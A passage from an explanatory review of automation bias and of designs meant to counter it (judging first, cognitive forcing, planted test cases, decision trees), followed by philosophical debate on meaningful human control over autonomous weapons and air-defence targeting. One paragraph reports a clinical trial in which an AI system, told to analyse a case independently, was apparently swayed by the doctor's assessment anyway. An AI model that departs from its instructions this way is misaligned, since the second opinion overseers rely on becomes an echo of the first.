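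A test with doctors was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI system's classification before giving their own, and half gave a provisional answer first. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but made its accuracy fall from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, then 50%, then 0% in the last ten.

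Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants could be right only by rejecting the AI's answer. Those who saw its answer first rejected it 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had already given their own. The second group's provisional answers did not become less accurate as the system failed, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 mentioned it when the researchers asked about changes.

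Entering a judgement before seeing the aid's answer can protect it from anchoring, but it does not stop a person from abandoning that judgement later. People who trust the aid too much may treat each disagreement as evidence that they are wrong. The experiment used one isolated task and a rapid decline that always ran in the same order, so a slower or patchier failure might produce a different result.

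When the aid is a language model, the designer also has to keep the person's answer away from it. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with clinicians in which an AI system received a doctor's assessment along with the case and instructions to analyse the case independently first. The transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced its analysis anyway. A second opinion influenced this way may repeat the first, so it is safer to run the model before giving it the doctor's answer.

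The main drawback of having people assess each case before they see the AI's output is that every case needs a second answer. But the procedure may make AI more acceptable to the people it affects. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were averse to diagnostic AI, but not when the physician made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

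### Cognitive forcing

Judging first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Designers who use these functions assume that people will accept a plausible answer without analysing it unless something interrupts them.

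Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021). Online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence level. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion.

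The results for 199 participants, counting only whether they picked the right ingredient to remove, were as follows:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right on all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people better at resisting wrong suggestions, but not significantly better overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that when it was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with explanations and about 67% with forcing. This loss seems to have offset most of the gain from resisting wrong suggestions. Forcing would therefore be more useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

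Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. Among people who scored high on it, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers to the AI-wrong questions from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

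The waiting design also involved a small deception, because participants read that the AI was "processing the image" when its suggestion was already fixed. A delay presented honestly would give people the same time to think, and it would still be effective when the operator understands how it works.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

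The type of question also affects over-reliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking both questions worked no better and may have worked worse. In a smaller set of interviews, though, users found the "what if" question more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective question.

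Dislike may matter less in jobs where mistakes are serious. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such interruptions better than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems. But an air-defence crew that has only ten seconds to act cannot use a technique that takes thirty, even if its members would tolerate the wait.

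### More time for uncertain cases

If people stop adjusting from an anchor because more thought takes time, an organisation can give them more time where it is most useful. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) first tested whether more time makes a difference. They showed 47 online workers an AI prediction of whether a student would pass a class and asked them to make their own. In some cases the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, and participants knew enough to question the result. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

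Time is limited, so the researchers divided it according to the AI's confidence. If a crew has an average of 10 seconds per aircraft and the aid is unsure about 20% of them, it could spend 6 seconds on each of the others and 26 on the uncertain ones:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10 seconds

In a second experiment, 479 people made the same kind of prediction. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI so that people had something to add. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Some of this group also saw whether its confidence was low or high. Other participants always had about 18 seconds.

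The gain came in cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. Participants who had extra time and knew the AI was unsure were right in 43.8% of these cases, compared with 37.5% for those who had only the extra time and 36.4% for those with constant time. People who saw no AI prediction were right in 61.8%, so the anchor kept much of its influence. The experiment cannot separate the extra time's contribution to the improvement from that of the confidence label.

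Overall accuracy was nearly the same with varied time and the label (61.9%), with constant time (61.5%), and for people working alone (61.9%). One reason is that participants who had only 10 seconds for the confident predictions, and no label explaining why, followed those predictions less often than people with more time did. They may have started to distrust the AI when they were rushed.

Giving more human attention to cases where an aid is less confident requires an aid whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. A confident mistake gets less attention than it would if people divided their attention equally among cases. The technique also requires cases that can wait. A hospital can put an uncertain scan aside for a longer look, but operators have limited time to assess an aircraft approaching at speed.

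### Questions and reasons against the advice

Extra time helps only if people use it to examine the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two designs meant to encourage this, both based on the assumption that people will trust a usually reliable system too much.

A reflection machine displays questions that the operator must consider before acting. Haselager and colleagues proposed it for medicine, where the software might point out that a patient is unusual, or ask about a less likely illness and what the recommendation may have left out. At the aircraft screen, it might ask which observation would make the operator call the aircraft friendly. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such questions carry less risk of automation bias than advice because they contain no answer to copy. This argument is only partly convincing, since always asking about signs of hostility could steer an operator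 as effectively as labeling the aircraft hostile.

Operators may also learn to type whatever clears the screen. To counter this, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable questions that follow up on what the person wrote, which language models make easier. However, they warn that the person and the model may adapt to each other and settle into a shallow routine. They also accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions made in seconds. A military could use the machines earlier, when a commander sets the limits of an operation or reviews a list of proposed targets.

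In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger write that there is no simple way to assess whether people are really reflecting, and they propose a questionnaire. A questionnaire measures how engaged people believe they are, so a trial would also need to measure how much they rely on the machine.

A defeater is a reason against a recommendation, and the system displays the two together. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data or the processing, for example by reporting radar interference on a track. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, for example by highlighting a civilian identification code on an aircraft that the aid has labelled hostile. For the Patriot crew in March 2003, the system might have displayed the Tornado's speed next to the much higher speed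 of the missile that the aircraft resembled. An operator can take in such a comparison within a few seconds if the designer has planned for it.

Software that holds contrary evidence could use it to correct its own recommendation, so a defeater is most useful when the evidence comes from a separate system or when its meaning depends on something only the operator knows. For example, the meaning of a missing identification signal depends on whether the crew has just heard that a friendly aircraft has electrical trouble.

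Defeaters can also cause too many false alarms. Suppose a warning appears for 75% of the aid's wrong labels and 10% of its correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the operator sees 75 justified warnings and 90 false alarms. If an improved aid gets only 20 wrong, the operator sees 15 justified warnings and 98 false alarms, so about 87% of the warnings are false. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may start to ignore defeaters or treat them as a formality. They support both designs mainly with argument and give no trial results for either.

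### When explanations help

An explanation describes how the aid reached its answer so that a person can find any mistakes. In the meal experiment, the display listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the AI's mistakes always came from missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. People could have found every mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, but those given explanations picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong.

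People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Who Does What?* cites Steyvers and colleagues' finding that explanations lead users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. In other experiments that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, in five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, an air-defence aid might show that wing shape contributed 60% to its label and speed 40%, but the operator could verify this only by classifying the aircraft again. If the display instead pointed to a missing identification signal, the operator could check that at a glance.

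*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm. If the screen also shows the patient's normal rate, a nurse can see that the alarm is irrelevant without knowing how the software works. The paper also recommends explaining a system's general limits, including the conditions in which it tends to fail, separately from the reasons for a particular answer.

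More explanation is not always better. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards meant to make a weapon's AI understandable add complexity and can weaken human control. More detail can also lead people to accept an AI's recommendations more often without helping them judge which ones to accept, a possibility that the targeting experiments with Israeli personnel did not rule out.

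Reviews have not found a reliable benefit from these interventions. According to Raees and Papangelis, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed research on automation bias and stressed the influence of explanations, expertise and knowledge of AI. In their own review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that interventions made reliance more appropriate in seven, made it less appropriate in five and had no clear effect in six.

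### Planted test cases

All these designs act when the system gives advice, but an operator who has stopped paying attention may not benefit from them. Attention fades when real targets are rare, so software can plant cases with known answers in the normal flow. The operator responds without knowing which cases are planted, and the software then reveals the answer and removes the planted case. Airport security uses this method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

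For a decision aid, the planted case could include wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI recommendations. It cites an experiment in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not fully prevent this. Planting such cases in live work would go further and would address the failure of most participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study to notice that the system was failing.

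If 20 of 1,000 approaching aircraft are hostile, adding 80 simulated hostile aircraft raises the hostile share from 2% to about 9%. Operators would meet a hostile aircraft five times as often and learn immediately whether they had recognised it. But they might become too ready to call real aircraft hostile. The simulated aircraft should therefore also include friendly ones that the aid has labelled hostile, so that operators practise rejecting false alarms.

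The results would also measure the operator's reliance, although a small number of planted mistakes gives only a rough estimate. An operator who accepts ten of 50 planted mistakes has an observed rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%.

An organisation can tell operators that some cases are planted without saying which, so the method does not depend on secrecy about how it works. The serious danger is that an operator mistakes a real attack for a test, or that a simulated aircraft sets off a real response. The software must remove each planted case before anyone can fire at it. The method suits long, quiet watches best, because in a crowded sky the planted cases would take attention from real aircraft.

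### Choosing when to advise

An aid does not have to give advice on every case. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two images showed the same face. In one condition, they saw the AI's answer only when it contradicted their own. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, and switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who always saw the advice.

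This design avoids an early anchor and many unnecessary messages, but it doesn't protect against shared mistakes. In about 26% of cases where the AI was wrong, the person had made the same mistake and so received no advice. Someone who knows the rule will interpret silence as agreement and may become more confident in a wrong answer.

Jalaeian and colleagues offer a scale for deciding how strongly a system should intervene. At the bottom, the system does nothing or displays information neutrally. Above that, it highlights something, recommends an answer, interrupts the person until they respond, or blocks the work until they meet some condition. At the top, it takes control. They advise designers to use the least assertive level that works, because a mistaken intervention does more harm when it is more forceful. They also say that people must always be able to take full control, and cite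 the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The researchers derived 14 such design rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. They write that the rules still need testing in practice.

A system can also hand whole cases to a person, as in the fact-checking experiment where people handled the statements the AI was least confident about. The system should hand over a case when the person is more likely than the machine to get it right. However, the cases that confuse the machine may also confuse the person. An operator who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time on average might be right only 55% of the time on the difficult ones, so an aid that is 60% sure about one of these should not hand it over. The system therefore needs records of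 how people perform on similar cases, not just their average accuracy.

People may want to decide more often than this rule would allow. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, studied simulated rescue work in which software allocated morally sensitive decisions to itself or to a person. The results suggest that people would rather be more involved than have the software be more autonomous, and that they take on more moral responsibility when the software explains the possible consequences. As with other automation, an operator who has not been following a track needs time to catch up, and one who receives only difficult cases loses practice with routine ones.

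### Decision trees that both partners can follow

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the decision. Its designers assume that people use few cues and often neglect base rates, so they provide a small set of cues in a tested order. The person can follow the tree from memory, and the machine can apply the same tree to its data.

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, that the aid flags 19 of them and 49 of the 980 friendly ones, and that 90% of hostile and 10% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an identification signal. A cautious tree has two questions:

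1. Has the aid flagged the aircraft? If not, label it friendly.
2. If so, has it answered the identification signal? If it has, label it friendly. Otherwise, label it hostile.

This tree correctly labels about 17 of the 20 hostile aircraft and mislabels about five friendly ones as hostile. A more aggressive tree uses the same questions but labels every flagged aircraft hostile straight away, along with any unflagged aircraft that does not answer. It identifies almost all 20 hostile aircraft but also mislabels about 142 friendly ones as hostile. The designer can therefore choose which mistake to risk by changing where the tree ends, and every user can see that choice.

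The evidence for such trees in human-machine teams is indirect. Take the Best, which also uses one cue at a time, matched or beat regression on stored data. According to Behavioral Scientist, simple models built from experts' own decisions typically outperform those experts because a model applies the rule the same way every time. In one study, models of clinical psychologists' judgements distinguished psychotic from neurotic patients better than most of the psychologists did.

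This suggests that the machine should apply the tree and the person should check whether its questions still make sense. A tree that relies on the identification signal would have made the same mistake in March 2003 if the Tornado's equipment had indeed lost power. But an operator who can read the tree can see that the decision depends entirely on that signal, which would be hard to discover in a model with thousands of inputs.

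### Costs, time pressure and who took part

| Technique | Bias it takes as given | Evidence | Main cost | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Anchoring | Mixed: less misleading of trainee teachers, no gain for doctors and medical students | Two answers per case | Only if there is time for both |
| Cognitive forcing | Quick acceptance | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, no overall gain | Effort, delay and dislike | Poor |
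| More time for uncertain cases | Anchoring | Helped only when the AI was unsure and wrong | Less time for other cases | Only if cases can wait |
| Reflection machines | Overtrust | Mainly argument; similar questions helped with AI plans | Time and routine answers | Poor |
| Defeaters | Overtrust | Mainly argument | False alarms | Good if few and brief |
| Explanations | Saving effort | Mixed; they help when checking is easy | Can increase over-reliance | Only if people can check at a glance |
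| Planted cases | Fading attention | In use at airports; recommended for medical training | Extra work and confusion with real cases | Best on quiet watches |
| Selective advice and handover | Anchoring and automation bias | Some gains in fact-checking, none overall in face matching | Silence can mislead | Good if handover comes early |
| Fast-and-frugal trees | Base-rate neglect and reliance on few cues | Indirect, from tests of similar rules | Ignores unusual evidence | Good |

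The best-known results on forcing and on dividing time come from online workers. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The doctors and veterinary radiologists had professional knowledge, but they worked on recordings and stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Airport screening is the exception, because the planted images appear during ordinary work, but looking for weapons in luggage is a different job from checking an aid's advice.

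Combining several techniques may not make up for the weak evidence on each. In the experiment with AI plans, two useful-looking questions together did no better than one. Every added question, warning or test case also leaves an air-defence crew less time for the next aircraft, so the crew would have to try the whole combination at the pace of real operations.

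## Meaningful human control and the biased operator

A crew that uses these design techniques may make fewer mistakes, but that does not prove the crew controls the weapon. An operator who accepts every label the aid gives will be as accurate as the aid but has no influence on which aircraft the unit attacks. Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to name what such an operator lacks.

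### The history of the term

Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 for Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons. The group is named after the article in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and argued that efforts to prohibit fully autonomous ones should focus on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, points out that the group at first said little about what such control would involve.

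This vagueness probably helped the phrase to spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) write that the phrase interested governments immediately, unlike calls for a ban, and that its "constructive ambiguity" could bring opposing states closer together. The vagueness also let diplomats discuss how much control people should have over weapons without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins. But it left basic questions open, such as whether people should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which they use it (Roff and Moyes, 2016).

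By 2025, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons was using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood suggests that some states saw the older phrase as too political, but regards the new one as a continuation of the same idea.

Wood argues that if "over individual attacks" means that a person must direct every attack as it happens, the principle is a "ban in disguise". It would rule out missile defence systems that militaries have used for decades, which often work too fast for a person to take part. It would also be hard to apply to ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, because nobody can foresee the conditions in which each one will land. Anyone who accepts these weapons cannot consistently demand direct control over every attack, but could still demand it for attacks on people or in places where civilians are likely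 to be.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone needs help outside fails the first condition, because he recognises a strong reason to act but cannot follow it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the process is not their own.

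Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for controlling a system, by which they mean a machine and the people and procedures around it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software gave the right answers by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on both what the system does and what it would do if the relevant facts were different.

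Operators can differ in the same way. In the running example, an operator who checks the identification signal is only slightly more accurate than one who accepts every label. But suppose the aid labels an airliner hostile when it seems friendly to the operator. A civilian identification signal will change the decision of the operator who checks for it, but not of the one who accepts every label.

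The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. They do not have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they had chosen to drink.

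Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Patriot crews were in a similar position before 2003, when they had to decide whether to fire without having learned about the system's known errors.

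An organisation cannot fix this just by naming someone as responsible. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have been enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and technology that gives them a real chance to act.

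Meeting both conditions does not make a system's actions right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack, has meaningful control of it.

In 2023, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for:

1. The designers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within them.
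2. The people and the machine have adequate and compatible models of the situation and of each other.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Clear links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An operator who overrates the aid lacks an adequate model of it. An operator with seven seconds per aircraft may have the authority to reject a label but not the ability to judge whether to reject it. The property about permitted situations is hard to achieve for a different reason. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) object in *Human control of AI systems* that designers cannot specify every relevant condition in a complex environment, where much is unknown and much changes.

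### Ranking forms of supervision

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey used the distinction between fast and slow thinking, which he calls "automatic" and "deliberative" reasoning, to judge how much control a person really has. His *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, states that deliberation needs attention and memory, so stress or a hurried decision easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning starts first, and it suppresses doubt, favours believing whatever someone suggests, and connects fragments of information into a coherent story. For example, an observer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles.

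Sharkey ranks five forms of supervision by how much room they leave for deliberation:

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies and selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
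| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable, because it also leaves no time for doubt |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks a target without human involvement | No human control |

Sharkey rejects level 3 even though it puts a person in the loop. This fits the finding that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action. The evidence for preferring level 2 is weaker. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from a language model, the groups did much worse on the questions the model got wrong. A list of three targets might similarly keep an operator from considering a fourth, or from deciding not to attack.

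The ranking also measures only control, not accuracy. An operator working at level 1 can deliberate and still be less accurate than an aid, and the captain of the Vincennes made the final decision himself. In a second paper from 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose using a version of Sharkey's levels without setting a single level for all weapons. "If-then" rules would set the required level for each use according to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. A ship under missile attack could then operate with less human control than a patrol in a city.

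### The challenge from inherent bias

Anyone who accepts both the account of tracking and the evidence on inherent bias faces an argument that meaningful control is impossible:

1. An operator has meaningful control only if their decisions respond to the relevant reasons.
2. Inherent biases systematically prevent people from responding to these reasons.
3. Nobody can remove these biases.
4. Therefore, no operator has meaningful control.

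As it stands, the argument is too strong. It implies that nobody controls anything, since soldiers with rifles and drivers of ordinary cars have the same biases. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by requiring only moderate responsiveness to reasons. The process that leads to an action must allow the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a wide enough range of situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise require a system to respond to reasons on enough occasions, and let the standard vary with the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

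Control can come in degrees. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as something a system can do more or less well, and Verhagen treats meaningful human control as a spectrum. A biased operator may therefore have less control than an unbiased one but still have enough.

This reply works less well if "enough" means enough on average. Suppose two operators each respond properly to the evidence about 94 of 100 aircraft. One operator's six errors are scattered, while the other misjudges all six medical flights because their unusual routes always look threatening. The second operator has no control over whether the unit attacks medical flights, despite having the same score as the first. Biases produce this kind of repeated error. A sensible standard would therefore require enough responsiveness to each important kind of reason, and a military would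 have to test for each one separately.

Wood objects to the first premise differently, by denying that control requires tracking moral reasons at all. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner sets. If a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit, the owner has a moral reason to make the room warmer, a reason the thermostat cannot track. The owner still controls the thermostat, and an owner who forgets to adjust it has used that control badly. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but is grossly negligent.

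The thermostat is a weaker counterexample if the "system" includes its owner, as it does for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The owner could have thought of the colleague and changed the setting, so the system as a whole could respond to the reason. The disagreement is then about people who have the means to respond but fail to because of how they think. Wood calls this poor use of control, but also writes that people who defer to a machine's recommendations are not meaningfully controlling anything. Bias can therefore remove control on Wood's view too.

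The relevant reasons may also fail to settle what to do, which Kozlovski calls "reasons underdetermination". For instance, a commander may find no single correct way to weigh the military value of a strike against the danger to civilians. Responding to reasons can still mean that irrelevant factors should not decide the matter, even when there is no one right answer. If a commander would approve a strike when the machine's recommendation comes first but reject it when the same recommendation comes last, the decision depends on an irrelevant factor, the recommendation's place in the sequence.

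The second premise is too strong. The West Point cadets, for example, seem to have kept most of their correct answers when the aid's advice was wrong. Bias reduced their responsiveness but did not eliminate it. Conditions at work can be much worse. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* treats merely having an operator "in the kill chain" as too loose a standard, because operators often have limited information and little time, and the way a system presents information can bias them.

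Heuristics can also help people respond to reasons. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that relying on shortcuts and analogies helps people notice what matters in a situation, even when they are not looking for it. They mention the "naked soldier" cases from the philosophy of war, in which a soldier sees an enemy bathing or enjoying the sun and hesitates to shoot, although the target is lawful. In their view, machines lack this sensitivity because nobody can write it down as rules, but systems that learn from examples do not need written rules. The cases still show that fast, intuitive judgement can respond to a moral reason that a list of lawful targets leaves out.

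The third premise is false for some biases, since the semester-long course in critical thinking greatly reduced several of them. It also confuses having a bias with letting it affect a decision, which a better screen or procedure may prevent even if the bias remains. The argument requires that nothing can prevent this effect, and the mixed evidence on accommodation does not support that claim.

An operator who has seconds to decide on a single recommendation, and cannot check it in that time, will often fail to respond to important reasons, even after a warning about automation bias. Such an operator does not give an organisation meaningful control over its weapon. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly warns that placing a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

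### Control exercised beforehand

If operators have too little time to respond to reasons, other people can do so earlier. Wood argues that a commander can control a weapon that nobody supervises during the attack by limiting its equipment, targets, location and hours of use. Sean Welsh distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and for Wood meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

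Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer. The commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers and builders are at home. The commander can also add a camera, require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must not attack.

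Some invented figures illustrate how much such a limit can achieve. Suppose the weapon attacks 95% of the tanks and 50% of the bulldozers in its area. During the day, the area contains 20 tanks and 30 bulldozers, so the weapon would attack 19 tanks and 15 bulldozers. At night, the area contains the same 20 tanks but only two bulldozers, so the weapon would attack 19 tanks and one bulldozer. The commander would prevent 14 wrongful attacks by using the weapon at night, even though it is no better at recognising bulldozers then.

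*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, "weaponeering", context control, predictability and accountability. A commander can exercise much of this control before launch by learning how the weapon behaves, matching it to the target and choosing where to use it. Commanders also usually have more time to deliberate when planning than operators do at an air-defence screen.

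Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control an action from far away and long before it happens, but they reject the suggestion that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough to guarantee such control. A general can follow every step of a procedure and still misunderstand an autonomous weapon. Drawing on the lawyer Dan Saxon, they list what a general would have to assess before using one, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk that the enemy will tamper with its software, the training of its operators and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

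Planners also have biases, which affect every attack under a plan, while an operator's bias affects one decision at a time. Wood and Rebera note that confirmation bias and framing matter a great deal when people use decision aids, but may have no effect on an autonomous system once it is intercepting missiles. Automation bias can still influence the earlier decision to hand over the task. In the tank example, a commander keen to attack might rely on an old report that farmers stop work at sunset and dismiss newer signs of a night harvest. If the area contains 20 bulldozers instead of two, the weapon will attack ten of them, or 50 if the commander uses the same plan in five similar areas.

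Wood and Rebera want commanders to take their own limits into account. They treat judgement as a resource that stress and fatigue use up. They think a commander should avoid opaque systems unless doing without one would leave the commander too exhausted to make later decisions responsibly, and no simpler system or colleague can help. For example, a commander who can manage the current threats but not a second front might let such a system launch interceptors against incoming missiles while still making the other decisions personally.

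This advice relies on people to know when their judgement is failing. Tired people may be poor judges of their own tiredness, and the bias blind spot may keep them from noticing their other errors. Wood and Rebera partly address this. They say that superiors should withhold such systems from commanders who lack self-knowledge, and that institutional rules can prompt commanders to reconsider a snap judgement. A fixed limit on hours of duty would be safer still, because it does not depend on how alert anyone feels.

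Circumstances may also change after launch. The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that control before activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, replies that people can still intervene in many defensive systems, and that if a weapon behaves unexpectedly, its makers did not test it properly. But Schraagen accepts that tests may not represent real battle conditions, and describes a commander who must decide under pressure whether to trust a system that an allied country developed and tested. The longer a weapon operates after launch, the more likely it is to encounter something its planners did not foresee, so limits on its operating time are especially important.

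### Extending or handing over the will

Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. A will-extending system carries out what a person has decided, and the person understands it well enough to foresee and limit its effects. With a will-offloading system, the person hands over the decision itself. An autonomous weapon can extend the will because someone must think through the targets, bystanders and limits before launching it. A decision aid often offloads the will because the person considers the matter only after seeing the machine's recommendation, under the influence of anchoring, framing and automation bias. A commander could therefore have more control over an unsupervised weapon than over strikes that a person approves one by one, which reverses the usual ranking of weapons and decision aids.

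The distinction is useful, but it describes ways of using a system better than it describes types of system. A commander who accepts a weapon's default settings without thinking has also handed over the decision. Commanders may also use a decision aid to choose the targets, place and hours for an autonomous weapon, and automation bias then enters the policy loop. But an operator who enters a label before seeing the aid's label has at least formed their own judgement. Wood accepts that some decision aids help people judge better, and that design and training make a large difference.

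### Control by the whole organisation

Control may also belong to a group. Targeting can involve hundreds of people over several months, and Schraagen argues that looking only at the operator is like blaming a nurse for a medication error that the hospital's organisation caused.

Schraagen's idea of bounded autonomy extends Simon's bounded rationality from people to machines. A machine with bounded autonomy acts independently only within limits that people have set. People decide matters of "mission autonomy", which covers what the system should do and under what constraints. "Platform autonomy" is the system's freedom to select and engage targets within those constraints. On this view, a weapon can have platform autonomy and still be under human control.

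*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) similarly describes control as emerging from many people and machines over a long period. Some moral decisions come well before a problem occurs and others during it. Tsamados and colleagues also conclude that control comes from people and machines acting together, not from human supervision alone. Supervisors can lose track of the situation and trust the system too much. They also cannot easily change a fixed division of tasks when conditions change, and they may focus on a system's technical performance and neglect other risks.

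A group can correct an individual's bias only if its members do not share it. Suppose an aid wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft hostile, and a reviewer misses 20 of these mistakes. An equally careful second reviewer, working independently, would miss four of those 20. But if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has already approved the labels, and so misses 80% of the remaining mistakes, 16 are left. Adding people may therefore achieve little unless some of them judge the evidence separately.

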